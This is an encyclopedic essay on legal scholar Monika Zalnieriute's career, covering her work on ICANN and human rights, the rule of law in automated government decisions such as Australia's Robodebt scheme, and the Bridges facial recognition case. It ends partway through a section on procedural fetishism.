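# Monika Zalnieriute: legal career and work on automated government, AI and the rule of law

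## European legal training and early work on internet governance, 2006 to 2018

Monika Zalnieriute (Žalnieriūtė in Lithuanian) is a Lithuanian legal scholar who works on technology, public law and human rights. She holds a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellowship, an EU research grant, at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and is a research professor in the law faculty of Vilnius University. She has written about data privacy, the bodies that run the internet's infrastructure, automated decisions by governments, and facial recognition. Her current project is about AI in the courts.

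Some terms come up throughout this work. The *rule of law* is the principle that officials must exercise public power under known, general rules that bind them too and that independent courts can enforce. *Automated decision-making* is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that affect people's rights or entitlements, such as how much a claimant owes a welfare agency. *Data privacy law*, which Europeans usually call data protection law, controls how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the private non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain name system, which matches names such as amnesty.org to the numerical addresses computers need. It incorporated in California in 1998, and the US government supervised it until 2016.

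Zalnieriute turned to automated government only after she moved to Sydney in 2018. Before that her main subjects were data privacy and ICANN.

### Training and doctorate

Zalnieriute earned a first-class LLB in European and international law at the University of the West of England in Bristol (2006–2009) and an LLM in European law at Leiden (2009–2010). She then completed a second LLM, in comparative, European and international law, at the European University Institute in Florence (2010–2011). She stayed in Florence for a PhD with Giovanni Sartor, a professor of legal informatics, and defended it on 11 June 2014.

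In the thesis, *Towards international data privacy cooperation* (2014), she asked how states might cooperate on data privacy when personal information crosses borders more easily than legal protection does. She started from a stalemate, which had arisen because the leading regulatory powers had each responded to new privacy problems in their own way. To explain it, she used rational choice and game theory, which model states as players pursuing their interests, and historical institutionalism, which is the study of how earlier policy choices constrain later ones.

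She then compared possible solutions. She judged proposals for a binding treaty, which she called "hard law dreams", difficult to realise. Customary international law binds states through consistent practice that they accept as law, so if data privacy were already a customary principle, mass surveillance would be illegal even without a treaty. But custom depends on what states do, and several were conducting surveillance. Under mutual recognition, countries would keep their own laws and accept one another's as good enough. National data privacy commissioners might also cooperate directly, as a network of regulators, without waiting for a diplomatic agreement.

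She concluded that effective cooperation needs some political commitment from states and support from private actors, and that both were missing in 2014. This was unsurprising, because a serious agreement would have needed the consent of governments that were running surveillance programmes like the US ones Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. By 2019, though, she was arguing that human rights online should not depend on private goodwill at all.

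### Reports on ICANN and the Melbourne fellowship

In 2013, while still a doctoral student, Zalnieriute did legal research for Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance. Her work on ICANN reached the public in June 2014, the month of her defence. The Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, published an analysis of ICANN's policies that she had written with Thomas Schneider. Milan and ten Oever (2017), in *Coding and encoding rights in internet infrastructure*, describe it as the first attempt from outside ICANN to measure its policymaking against human rights. (Niels ten Oever worked at Article 19, the free-expression organisation that commissioned her next reports, so this is not quite a neutral verdict.)

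Whether ICANN had anything to do with human rights was still disputed. Its chair, Steve Crocker, said in October 2014 that he saw no connection between the two. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar who co-founded ICANN's constituency for non-commercial users, was more receptive to the idea. In a mailing-list exchange that July, *human rights in ICANN* (2014), he hoped that a new report, apparently the Council of Europe's, would correct the "more ignorant board members". He also thought its authors had a romantic view of governments as guardians of rights online.

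The Council of Europe analysis had dealt with the duty of governments to protect human rights. The two reports she wrote for Article 19 in 2015 dealt with ICANN itself, and *ICANN'S corporate responsibility to respect human rights* examined its responsibilities as a corporation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises a paper with the same title, almost certainly hers, which recommends the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as ICANN's framework. Under these principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid harming human rights, check their operations for such harm and mitigate what they find. The principles are not binding, so in 2015 she still appears to have put her hopes in a voluntary standard. The paper proposed that ICANN adopt the principles in stages, beginning with its policy-making process.

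When she arrived at Melbourne Law School in 2016, she was on the executive committee of ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which represents non-commercial interests within the body that drafts policy for generic domains such as .com. She therefore wrote her articles on ICANN as a participant in the dispute, and in them she thanks several colleagues from the non-commercial side by name.

The Melbourne fellowship ran until 2018, with funding of about A$375,000, for a project on the digital rights of marginalised groups, in particular LGBTI people and big data. The dispute over the .gay domain is the clearest link between that subject and ICANN. The international LGBTI federation ILGA backed an application to run .gay on behalf of the community. Activists protested that ICANN's handling of the application disregarded LGBTI people's freedom of expression and assembly, and in May 2019 ICANN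 gave the domain to a private applicant instead. Zalnieriute wrote about .gay in a 2017 book chapter and returned to it in later articles. The case suited her purpose well because a seemingly technical allocation determined who would control a community's own name online.

### The case for binding duties

During these years, Zalnieriute developed the argument that international law should place human rights duties directly on private internet bodies. She set it out in full in *From Human Rights Aspirations to Enforceable Obligations by Non-State Actors* (2019), an article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*.

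She starts from the fact that human rights treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The legal analysis in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) still finds that private actors have no such obligation, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) also places the formal duties primarily on states. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (2025) describes an indirect route: people cannot sue a company under the European Convention on Human Rights, but they can complain that their state failed to protect them from one. This is of limited use against ICANN because its home state, the US, is not a party to the Convention.

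ICANN is a private corporation whose work has public effects. When Zalnieriute wrote about it, representatives of 154 governments sat on its advisory committee, and its WHOIS policy required anyone in the world who registered a domain name to hand over personal data. Yet because ICANN is private, the US Bill of Rights does not constrain it, and human rights legislation elsewhere mostly applies to public bodies.

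Domain name disputes show the effect of this. Anyone who registers a name under .com or .org must accept ICANN's Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), under which private panels decide trademark owners' claims to the name. A registrant who loses has no internal appeal, and in 2015 the High Court in London held that the policy doesn't give the registrant a separate claim in court either. Trademark owners can therefore rely on a binding contract, while registrants have no comparable protection for their free speech and right to a fair procedure. Zalnieriute calls this a "human rights vacuum" and argues that it appears wherever commercial obligations in *hard law*, which courts can enforce, conflict with human rights in *soft law*, the declarations and principles that courts cannot enforce. In *Reinvigorating human rights in internet governance* (2020), she proposed changes to the UDRP,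 including an appeal procedure, disclosure of panelists' conflicts of interest and explicit recognition of access to the courts.

Voluntary commitments seem unlikely to fill the vacuum. The usual theory of corporate social responsibility relies on customers, investors and campaigners to penalise bad behaviour, but ICANN has no competitors and no customers in the ordinary sense, so nobody can punish it by going elsewhere. Zalnieriute also argues on moral grounds that an ordinary company can cite its need for profit when it asks for lighter duties, but a non-profit that exists to serve the public cannot. She adds that dozens of letters about WHOIS from European data protection authorities and campaign groups had changed very little.

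The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly to private bodies and carries fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover, then took effect in May 2018. ICANN had asked for a one-year exemption, failed to get it, and brought in an emergency policy just before the deadline. It also asked German courts to make one registrar, EPAG, keep collecting the full set of data, but the courts refused. The dispute is now over who may see registration data that is no longer public. According to CADE's *ICANN approves governance updates and key operational decisions* (2026), ICANN's Board declined in March 2026 to adopt a proposed system for handling requests for this data and asked for more policy work.

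This is the best evidence in the Yale article, because it shows the same organisation dealing with the same policy before and after a duty became enforceable. But it supports binding law in general more than it supports her choice of instrument. The GDPR is EU legislation, and it applied to a Californian corporation without any change to international human rights law. Zalnieriute finds domestic law less appealing for a body whose policies apply everywhere. She looks instead to international law, where governments had begun negotiating a first draft of a UN treaty on business and human rights in October 2018. She leaves the design and enforcement of such a treaty to others, which is a large omission given that attempts to bind multinationals go back to the 1970s.

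Zalnieriute argues that binding duties would put human rights on the same legal footing as the commercial claims that now override them. They would also give individuals a legal basis to sue, since there can be no remedy for breach of a duty that does not exist. Her remaining reason is that private bodies already do work that courts used to do. After the EU's top court recognised a "right to be forgotten", Google had to weigh one person's privacy against everyone else's freedom of expression for each request, and human rights law does not bind Google in that task as it would bind a state.

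### ICANN's human rights bylaw

As part of the reforms that ended US supervision, ICANN added to its bylaws a "Core Value" of "respecting internationally recognized human rights as required by applicable law". Campaigners had lobbied for it and counted it as a success. Zalnieriute (2020) examined the text phrase by phrase in *Human Rights Rhetoric in Global Internet Governance* and concluded that it carries little, if any, legal weight.

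The phrase "as required by applicable law" does the most to weaken ICANN's human rights bylaw. It limits the bylaw to rights that some law already obliges ICANN to respect. International human rights law imposes no such obligation because it is addressed to states, and national human rights statutes seldom apply to private organisations. That leaves data protection law, anti-discrimination law, some labour standards, and the criminal law on gross abuses, all of which ICANN would have to obey without the bylaw. The official framework for interpreting the text also stresses that human rights are a "Core Value" and not one of the "Commitments", which have their own section.

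A further sentence provides that the Core Value "does not obligate ICANN to enforce its human rights obligations", or anyone else's, against other parties. Zalnieriute suggests that ICANN is perhaps only declining to police others, which she thinks makes little sense because it has no enforcement powers, or perhaps excusing itself from its own obligations. Her reading seems strained, because the phrase "against other parties" points to the first meaning. That meaning also makes sense, since in the Yale article she herself describes ICANN as exerting regulatory authority over registrants across the world. Someone who worries about that authority might well want a clause that keeps ICANN from using it in the name of human rights. *Request for comments on ICANN's CCWG Accountability draft proposal*, a template comment for civil society groups, welcomed this same distinction between respecting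 rights and enforcing them.

Her stronger argument rests on an older document, ICANN's Articles of Incorporation, which commit it to act in conformity with "relevant principles of international law". The company ICM Registry relied on this commitment when it challenged ICANN's refusal to approve the .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN replied that such principles did not bind a private body, and that the "relevant" ones were in any case those directed at internet concerns, such as freedom of expression or trademark law. In 2010 the arbitration panel rejected that narrow interpretation. Zalnieriute argues that if freedom of expression is a relevant principle, as ICANN itself said, then ICANN has already promised to honour it. An independent review panel could hold it to that promise, which would make some human rights duties enforceable without a new treaty.

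She doubted that this would happen because, in her account, only the .xxx case had ever gone to independent review. That is a mistake, and the ICANN page she cites for it dates from 2010. CircleID's *ICANN to Reconsider the .Amazon Domain Applications* (2017) reports on another review, in which the panel found that the Board had failed to show public policy reasons for rejecting Amazon's application for the .amazon domain, which Brazil and Peru had opposed. Still, the claimants in both cases were companies that wanted to run a domain, which fits her wider complaint about whose interests ICANN's procedures serve.

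### The danger of a wider remit

Many people who wanted ICANN to respect human rights were afraid of giving it more responsibilities. In January 2016, ICANN's Board also warned, in *Board remarks on Human Rights, IRP and Community IRP*, that the draft bylaw could "greatly expand" its obligations. That October, Mueller argued on the Internet Governance Project's site that the campaign was wrong to adopt the UN Guiding Principles. He wrote that those principles deal with supply chains and contractors, and that applying them to ICANN could lead it to investigate the business practices of thousands of registries and registrars. The worry extends to content, because an organisation with a duty to protect people from abuses by others, and with influence over whether a website keeps its domain name, would soon face demands to take websites down.

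The main counterargument that Zalnieriute addresses in the Yale article is that human rights duties would politicise ICANN, because its member governments disagree about free speech and privacy. She answers that these disagreements have not stopped governments from accepting binding norms for themselves. In response to the worry that such duties would widen ICANN's remit, she argues that ICANN is already drifting into policing content under pressure from copyright holders. Binding duties would restrain that drift better than voluntary ones, in her view, because ICANN would have to take them seriously when they conflicted with commercial interests. A paper from ICANN's own working group records that some participants also wanted a human rights commitment to keep the organisation out of content regulation.

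Which side is right depends on the kind of duty. A duty not to violate rights through its own policies would narrow what ICANN may do, while a duty to protect people from third parties would widen it. Zalnieriute does not choose between them, but she cites scholars who favour positive duties for corporations and argues that ICANN's duties should go well beyond those of a business. Her reply therefore works only for part of what she might be proposing.

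Mueller's own proposal avoids the problem by having human rights experts assess every ICANN policy before it takes effect, with policies that fail going back for reconsideration. Zalnieriute saw a weakness in ICANN's version of this idea, because the Board can "factor in" human rights and still decide against them. Progress has been slow. ICANN published its first human rights impact assessment in May 2019, but it covered staffing, procurement, meetings and security, and no domain name policy. The Board adopted the framework for the bylaw that November. No policy working group carried out such an assessment as part of its work until December 2025, according to CADE's *Latin Script Diacritics PDP advances policy work*. That assessment concerned accented letters in domain names, so it hardly tested whether ICANN would put a registrant's rights ahead of the interests of a trademark owner or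 a police force.

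## UNSW Sydney and Macquarie: automated government decisions and the rule of law, 2018 to early 2021

In 2018 Zalnieriute joined the University of New South Wales (UNSW Sydney) as a research fellow at the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation. There she shifted her research from ICANN to governments, and to whether the legal controls on officials still work when software makes part of the decision.

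### The Allens Hub

The Hub is a partnership between UNSW's law school and the commercial law firm Allens. They announced it in November 2017, and Allens initially funded it for three years. By 2020, according to the Allens Hub's *Annual Report* for that year, it had 46 affiliated researchers and research students, who worked in "streams" on subjects such as financial technology and cyber security. The streams were small, and in 2020 the Hub approved A$57,494 in new funding for all of them combined. Zalnieriute led the "Technologies and the Rule of Law" stream, which the Hub ran with UNSW's Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law.

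The Hub put much of its effort into submissions to parliamentary and government inquiries. It listed 19 for 2020, and Zalnieriute co-wrote nine of them. Three of hers, all from one week in May, were about COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app. Others dealt with online advertising and with the law that makes telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications. In February 2020 she and a colleague, Genna Churches, also gave oral evidence to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security in Canberra. The Hub reports that another parliamentary committee, on human rights, cited its COVIDSafe submission, but it is unclear whether the submission changed anything.

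### Two kinds of automation

The stream's best-known work is *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, which Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019) published in the *Modern Law Review*. Lyria Bennett Moses directed the Hub, and George Williams, a constitutional lawyer, was dean of UNSW Law. Zalnieriute and her co-authors note that governments already use automation in decisions on matters as different as social security payments and time in detention, and they distinguish two ways of automating decisions.

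With *pre-programmed rules*, people write the decision rules in advance. For example, an expert system might take a claimant's age, income and savings and calculate their pension with a formula. With *predictive inferencing*, the software derives its rules from historical data. The usual method is supervised machine learning. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and the software finds patterns that predict the outcomes of new cases, without anyone having to write down or even know those patterns.

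The authors measure both kinds against the rule of law. In a related book chapter, *Automating government decision-making* (2021), they say they chose this standard because it is accepted worldwide as a guide to how governments should behave, and that they do not mean to add to its many definitions. *Submission to the OHCHR Thematic Report to the United Nations General Assembly*, which Zalnieriute wrote with Bennett Moses and three others in June 2019, identifies the three rule-of-law concepts they considered most widely accepted across political systems: transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law.

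Automation based on pre-programmed rules is strongest on consistency, because the software applies the same rule in every office every day, which no large group of officials manages. A predictive system also gives the same output for the same inputs, but the people it affects can seldom work out that output in advance, and it may change when developers retrain the system on new data.

An agency that uses pre-programmed rules can publish them, though it may choose not to, and a lawyer with some technical help can compare the published rules with the statute. A predictive system is harder to make transparent, because even its full code may not contain anything that a court would recognise as a reason. Secrecy often makes this worse. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing even though the company behind the score would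 not disclose how it weighed the factors.

Both kinds of software can support equality before the law because friendship and bribes don't influence their results. But a predictive system learns from what officials did in the past, so it can repeat unequal treatment. If police searched one neighbourhood more than another, the data will show more offenders there, and the system may then recommend more searches there.

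Zalnieriute and her co-authors conclude that automation can both enhance and detract from rule-of-law values. This is surely right, although the same is true of most administrative reforms. Their distinction between the two kinds of automation is more useful, because it helps readers see where problems may arise. Huggins (2021) cites the article for this distinction in *Addressing Disconnection*. She also cites the article among the works that see a tension between automation and the rule of law, a point on which she finds scholars divided.

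Huggins shows that pre-programmed rules are hard to get right. Programmers prefer questions with a yes or no answer, while statutes often ask an official to weigh several factors or interpret an ambiguous term. Statutes also change, and between 2013 and 2017 parliament amended Australia's Social Security Act about once a month on average. Australian courts do not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the code has to match the interpretation a court would adopt. But a court will not give its interpretation until someone brings a dispute, which may be years after the software went into use. Until then, the software can repeat the same error in every case.

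### Robodebt

This is more or less what happened in Australia's welfare system. In July 2016, according to the Law Council's *Centrelink's Compliance Program*, the social security agency Centrelink launched an online system for raising and recovering debts from people it thought it had overpaid. Critics named it Robodebt. The system compared annual pay information from the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, and prompted them to explain any mismatch. If someone failed to reply or could not produce enough documents, according to Uniting Communities' *Impact of the failed compliance program at Centrelink*, the system used a fortnightly income figure derived from the tax data.

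But entitlement to these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual total. In an example with invented figures and simpler rules than the real ones, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, earns nothing in them, and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500.

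Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, which makes $1,000 each, so the system treats her as though she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. On that assumption, she should have received only

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

each time, and Centrelink overpaid her by $450. Over 13 fortnights, this comes to a debt of $5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

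Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who move on and off welfare are the least likely to do so. Uniting Communities cites government data showing that about one in five debts were either wrong or waived by the agency. The true error rate may well have been higher, since many people will have paid because they no longer had payslips from years earlier.

Robodebt used a simple, easily checked pre-programmed rule rather than machine learning, so the opacity of modern AI played no part in its failure. The scheme was opaque because, as the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) points out, the letters did not explain how Centrelink had calculated the debt. Recipients who didn't know about the averaging could hardly object to it.

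Robodebt also exposes a gap in the three values from the UN submission. The scheme was consistent, because it applied one formula to everybody, and it treated people equally in a formal sense. Its worst defect was that the government had no legal authority for it. Two headings in a report by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs read "Averaged income isn't real income" and "Income averaging is not a legal proof of debt". A third concerns the reversal of the onus of proof, since in practice recipients had to disprove debts that the agency had never established. Legality could perhaps fit under "accountability", but it is so basic to the rule of law that it deserves its own place.

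It got one in the October 2019 submission that Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams made to a Senate inquiry into the scheme. The *Submission to Inquiry into Centrelink's Compliance Program* (2019) is a short letter with the *Modern Law Review* article attached, and it sets out four principles for automated systems:

- They should comply fully with the law, which may have to change before the system starts.
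- They should leave room for human judgement at all key points.
- They should be transparent, with access to the algorithms and code wherever possible.
- They should assume that errors will occur, and so provide clear public information and an easy way to dispute a result.

The authors give the senators an example of better practice, the automated system of Sweden's National Board of Student Finance, which their article also discusses. The comparison is helpful because it separates automation itself from the way Australia had introduced it.

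The first principle matters most. Manthorpe (2019), in *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*, gives some evidence for this, although he was writing as Commonwealth Ombudsman and not making that argument. His office, which investigates complaints about government agencies, had watched the system since July 2016. In April 2017 it made eight recommendations to improve "fairness, transparency and usability", and two years later it found that the government had carried out most of them. The debts were still unlawful. Better letters and a better website could help people correct a wrong figure, but they could not give the debts a legal basis. The last two of the four principles would have helped in much the same way, and Zalnieriute would soon become far more critical of such remedies.

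The principle of human judgement also has a drawback, because similar cases may be decided differently wherever an official can intervene. More discretion may therefore reduce the consistency that made automation attractive. Australian law already requires a human role. In the 2018 tax case *Pintarich*, the Full Federal Court treated a human mental process as part of what makes something a legal decision. Huggins sees a gap here, because much automated decision-making involves little or no human thought, and people may find it hard to challenge in court something that does not legally count as a decision.

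Litigation led the government to concede, and nothing suggests that the UNSW letter contributed. In November 2019, seven weeks after the letter, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised by averaging against Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, was not valid. A class action followed, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021. *Automated Decisionmaking in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) reports that he called the programme a "shameful chapter". Neither case produced a contested ruling on the scheme's legality, since the government conceded the first and settled the second.

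Estimates of the number of victims vary. Recanati writes that the system wrongly flagged over 381,000 people, but according to Murphy's judgment, that is roughly how many had paid money back, out of some 433,000 with unlawful debts. Ng (2025) writes in *Robogovt* that over 600,000 people had inflated debt calculations.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found the scheme unfair and illegal, and made 57 recommendations. It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not be consistent with the legislation. A list of design principles might not have prevented the scheme, since officials who didn't follow their own lawyers' advice might not have followed academics' advice either. Ng's answer, in a book discussed in AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*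 (2025), is to rely more on managerial controls inside agencies and less on courts and parliaments alone.

The Hub returned to the subject in 2023 in a joint submission to the Royal Commission (Allens Hub, 2023). The first requirement it listed was that the agency bear the burden of proof. This is a more precise remedy for Robodebt than anything in the 2019 letter, whose general demand for legal compliance only implies this requirement. But a good written rule has not been enough to prevent unlawful automated decisions. AUSPUBLAW describes concerns about a "Robodebt 2.0" after a newer automated welfare system acted unlawfully against 964 jobseekers.

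### "The Rule of Law 'By Design'?"

The June 2019 submission had argued that whether automated systems respect the rule of law "ultimately hinges on the appropriateness of design choices". If so, perhaps engineers could build legal values into a system from the start and make violations impossible. In *The Rule of Law "By Design"?* (*Tulane Law Review*, 2021), Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams ask whether technologies that embed rule-of-law values promote the rule of law. This is a good question because embedding those values and promoting the rule of law are separate things, and the three technologies they discuss show how much the two can differ.

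Blockchain, the simplest case, is a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, and enthusiasts have promoted it as a cure for corruption. It would stop a clerk from secretly changing the recorded owner of a piece of land, but the clerk could still take a bribe to enter the wrong owner initially, and that false entry would then be as hard to change as a true one.

Governments have also used technology to modernise elections, promising more transparency and less human error and fraud. But ordinary voters can't watch a program add up votes the way they can watch a count of paper ballots. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the country's voting machines in 2009 largely for this reason. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. A voting machine might therefore be more accurate and still make it harder for the public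 to hold anyone to account.

The third case is China's Social Credit System, which promises perfectly predictable, consistent and equal enforcement of the law. Here the technology might deliver two of the three values from the UN submission and still leave citizens without the rule of law, because the principle also requires that the rules bind the rulers and that independent courts can say so. No amount of consistency in applying rules to citizens will provide that. (The promise is itself exaggerated. In practice the system is a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes, and officials run much of it by hand.)

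In answer to the title's question, software therefore seems able to embody some of the values but not to guarantee the rule of law. A program can apply a rule the same way every time, but it cannot ensure that the rule is lawful or that a minister will obey a court that strikes it down. Robodebt supports this view better than the earlier emphasis on design, because averaging was an appropriate design for its makers' aim of recovering money cheaply. The error lay in what they wanted the software to do, and in the failure of everyone who could have stopped them.

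Design still has some value. A system that could not issue a debt notice until an official had recorded evidence for each fortnight would have prevented a great many false debts. But someone has to require that feature, and someone else has to be able to sue if the agency removes it. The idea of a rule of law by design is wrong if it means replacing these people with software.

### Macquarie and the DECRA

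Zalnieriute's fellowship at the Hub lasted until August 2020. According to the Hub's annual report, its fellow left early to secure a job because UNSW was not hiring, and the Hub could not appoint another until Allens renewed its sponsorship. Australian universities were losing income from international students in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

She moved to Macquarie Law School, also in Sydney. Macquarie University's *ARC success for five rising research stars*, on awards announced on 3 November 2020, describes her as having "recently joined". By 26 April 2021 she was a senior lecturer at UNSW, according to the Allens Hub's *Hub member commences work on distinguished grant worth $427,000* (2021). Her Macquarie post therefore lasted less than nine months, starting between August and early November 2020 and ending by late April 2021.

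Her later CVs omit Macquarie and date the UNSW lectureship from 2020. That date could be right if she returned to UNSW before the end of the year, but Macquarie's announcement welcoming her was made at the time and is stronger evidence than a CV written years later. Macquarie's research database is less helpful. It lists her at the law school for a talk on "Rule of Law by Design?" in London in November 2020, which fits, but also for a talk in The Hague in June 2019, when she was still at the Hub. The database evidently applied the Macquarie affiliation to her earlier work. She kept her ties to UNSW in the meantime, since two of her nine submissions with the Hub date from November and December 2020.

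The award Macquarie was celebrating was a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a competitive Australian Research Council fellowship worth A$426,530 that ran from 2021 to 2024. Zalnieriute had applied through UNSW, and when she returned there, the Hub placed the project in a new stream called "AI and Law".

The project, "AI Decision-Making, Data Privacy and Discrimination Laws", examines whether privacy and discrimination laws can prevent AI from discriminating against groups that have long suffered discrimination, such as women, LGBTI people and racialised communities. The plan was to combine empirical research on Australia with comparisons to the US and the EU. The project continues the work of her Melbourne fellowship on LGBTI people and big data, but shifts the focus to government and corporate decisions.

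Data privacy law deals with information, and discrimination law with how an organisation treats people. The two are worth studying together because a predictive system can escape challenge under both. It might never receive a person's sexual orientation and still treat gay applicants worse, because it has found a pattern in their shopping or browsing that correlates with being gay. The applicants may not think of privacy law, since they gave nobody the sensitive information, and they are unlikely to bring a discrimination claim when they don't know that the pattern exists.

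## Facial recognition and the limits of procedural safeguards, 2021 to 2024

During her DECRA fellowship, Zalnieriute turned to police surveillance. *Live facial recognition* is software that compares the faces of people passing a video camera with a list of wanted faces in real time. *Burning Bridges* (2021), her article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, is about the first successful legal challenge to police use of it, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). She thought the ruling would help this kind of surveillance more than stop it, and over the next three years she developed a general theory of why such victories achieve less than hoped.

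### The South Wales case

South Wales Police called its system AFR Locate. Officers loaded a watchlist of photographs, which could include suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and anyone else the police wanted intelligence about. A camera filmed the crowd, and the software measured the features of every face it detected and compared the result with the watchlist. If it found no match, it deleted the face data immediately. If it found one, an officer looked at the images and decided whether to stop the person.

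The force received £2.6 million for the pilot. It used AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at concerts, sporting events, royal visits and protests, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Nearly all belonged to people who were not on any list. Zalnieriute's later book chapter *Power and Protest* gives figures for January to August 2019, when the force scanned over 50,000 faces and identified nine people for arrest, or about one for every 5,600 faces.

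Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras in Cardiff city centre in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he asked the High Court to review the system's legality. The court ruled against him in September 2019 because it thought existing law controlled the technology well enough. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

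The first successful ground was that officers had too much discretion. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", which means under clear and foreseeable rules. Neither the national code on surveillance cameras nor the force's own policies limited whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could send the cameras. The second ground was about the force's data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that the law requires in advance. The force had assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8, and so had not assessed the risks properly. The third was about the public sector equality duty, under which public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The court did not find that the software made more mistakes with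 these groups, but it held that the force should have tried to find out, which it had never done.

Lawyers differed on how much Bridges had won. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, called the ruling an important decision for the regulation of state surveillance. *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a commentary from the barristers' chambers Deka Chambers, carried the headline "a narrow victory for the Claimant". Zalnieriute went further and argued that the police had gained from the judgment in the long run.

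### Her objections to the ruling

One of the grounds Bridges lost on was proportionality, the question of whether the benefits of an intrusion justify its harm. The court had already found the system unlawful and did not need to decide this, but it did, and sided with the police. It called the impact on Bridges "negligible" and added that such an impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". Zalnieriute objects that this divides the surveillance of a whole population into small separate harms, none of which counts for much. She has a good point, because a court that counts the benefit to the whole public should also count the harm to everyone affected, and this one counted only the harm to Bridges.

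But Zalnieriute overstates what the court decided when she writes that it found facial recognition acceptable even for identifying and tracking "very large numbers of people". The judges weighed only the effect on one man on two occasions, because his original claim had gone no further. Their view on proportionality also does not bind later courts, because it made no difference to the result. A claimant who sets out the effect on everyone in the crowd could still ask a court to decide differently.

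Zalnieriute's second objection concerns protest. People who can demonstrate anonymously are less afraid of reprisals, so facial recognition cameras may keep some of them at home. Because the cameras never scan these people, a count of scanned faces leaves out this harm. The court refused to consider "hypothetical scenarios". It also had little occasion to consider this harm because, as Zalnieriute acknowledges, Bridges had dropped his claims about free expression and assembly before the High Court hearing. Her evidence for this chilling effect is plausible but indirect. The studies she cites mostly measure whether people share opinions when they feel watched or outnumbered, not whether they attend demonstrations where police use facial recognition.

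She also thought the court was too lenient about trade secrets. The court accepted that details of the data used to train the software were commercially confidential, but held that the police still had their own duty to check for bias. Zalnieriute wanted police forces to use only open-source software, bought under public contracts. She cited a 2019 Washington State bill whose first draft would have required vendors to open their systems to independent testing, a requirement that was later dropped.

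The testing seems more useful than the open code, because finding out how often a face-matching program misidentifies black women requires running it on a great many faces, not just reading it. Zalnieriute also makes the large concession, in passing, that commercial secrecy may prevent British public bodies from using the technology at all if that secrecy stops them from meeting the equality duty. Elsewhere in the article she describes the court's requirements under that duty as minimal and formalistic.

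Her last objection was that the court let a police force's own published policy count as "law" under Article 8. She predicted that each force would write different rules, leaving regulation fragmented and ad hoc. She wanted national legislation instead, but did not expect Parliament to pass the bill then before it, which would have banned the technology.

### British policing after Bridges

The bill never became law, and police use has grown as she expected. She was only partly right about fragmentation. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition that covers watchlists and the choice of locations. This gave forces a common starting point she had not foreseen. But the guidance is not legislation, and each force still has its own policy and compiles its own watchlists. In January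 2024 a House of Lords committee questioned whether the technology had a clear legal basis and called for legislation.

The government expanded police use of the technology before legislating for it. In August 2025 it announced ten new camera vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it said it would increase the number to 50. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework. At the start of 2026, more than five years after the ruling, Britain still had no statute written for police facial recognition. The police relied on their common law powers, general data protection and human rights law, the national guidance and local policies. "Ad hoc" is a fair description of this arrangement, even if the local rules have diverged less than Zalnieriute feared.

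### Procedural fetishism

Zalnieriute treated Bridges as one example of a wider pattern. *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021) had already named the corporate version, in which a company draws attention to its openness and so away from questions about its power and policies. *Against Procedural Fetishism* (2023), her article in the *Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies*, extends the criticism to states and to procedures in general. She uses *procedural fetishism* to mean relying on safeguards such as transparency, audits and impact assessments in place of limits on what companies and states may do. She also adapted the article as a book chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*.

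Many scholars have argued that due process should restrain technology companies as it restrains states, because the companies have state-like power over speech, commerce and elections. Zalnieriute replies that a fair procedure does not settle whether anyone should have such power. Regulators and judges like procedures because people who disagree about outcomes can often agree on a process, and so avoid the harder decision to prohibit something. Companies like them because a better process can gain them trust without any change to their policies, since psychologists have found that people judge the fairness of a decision largely by how it was reached.

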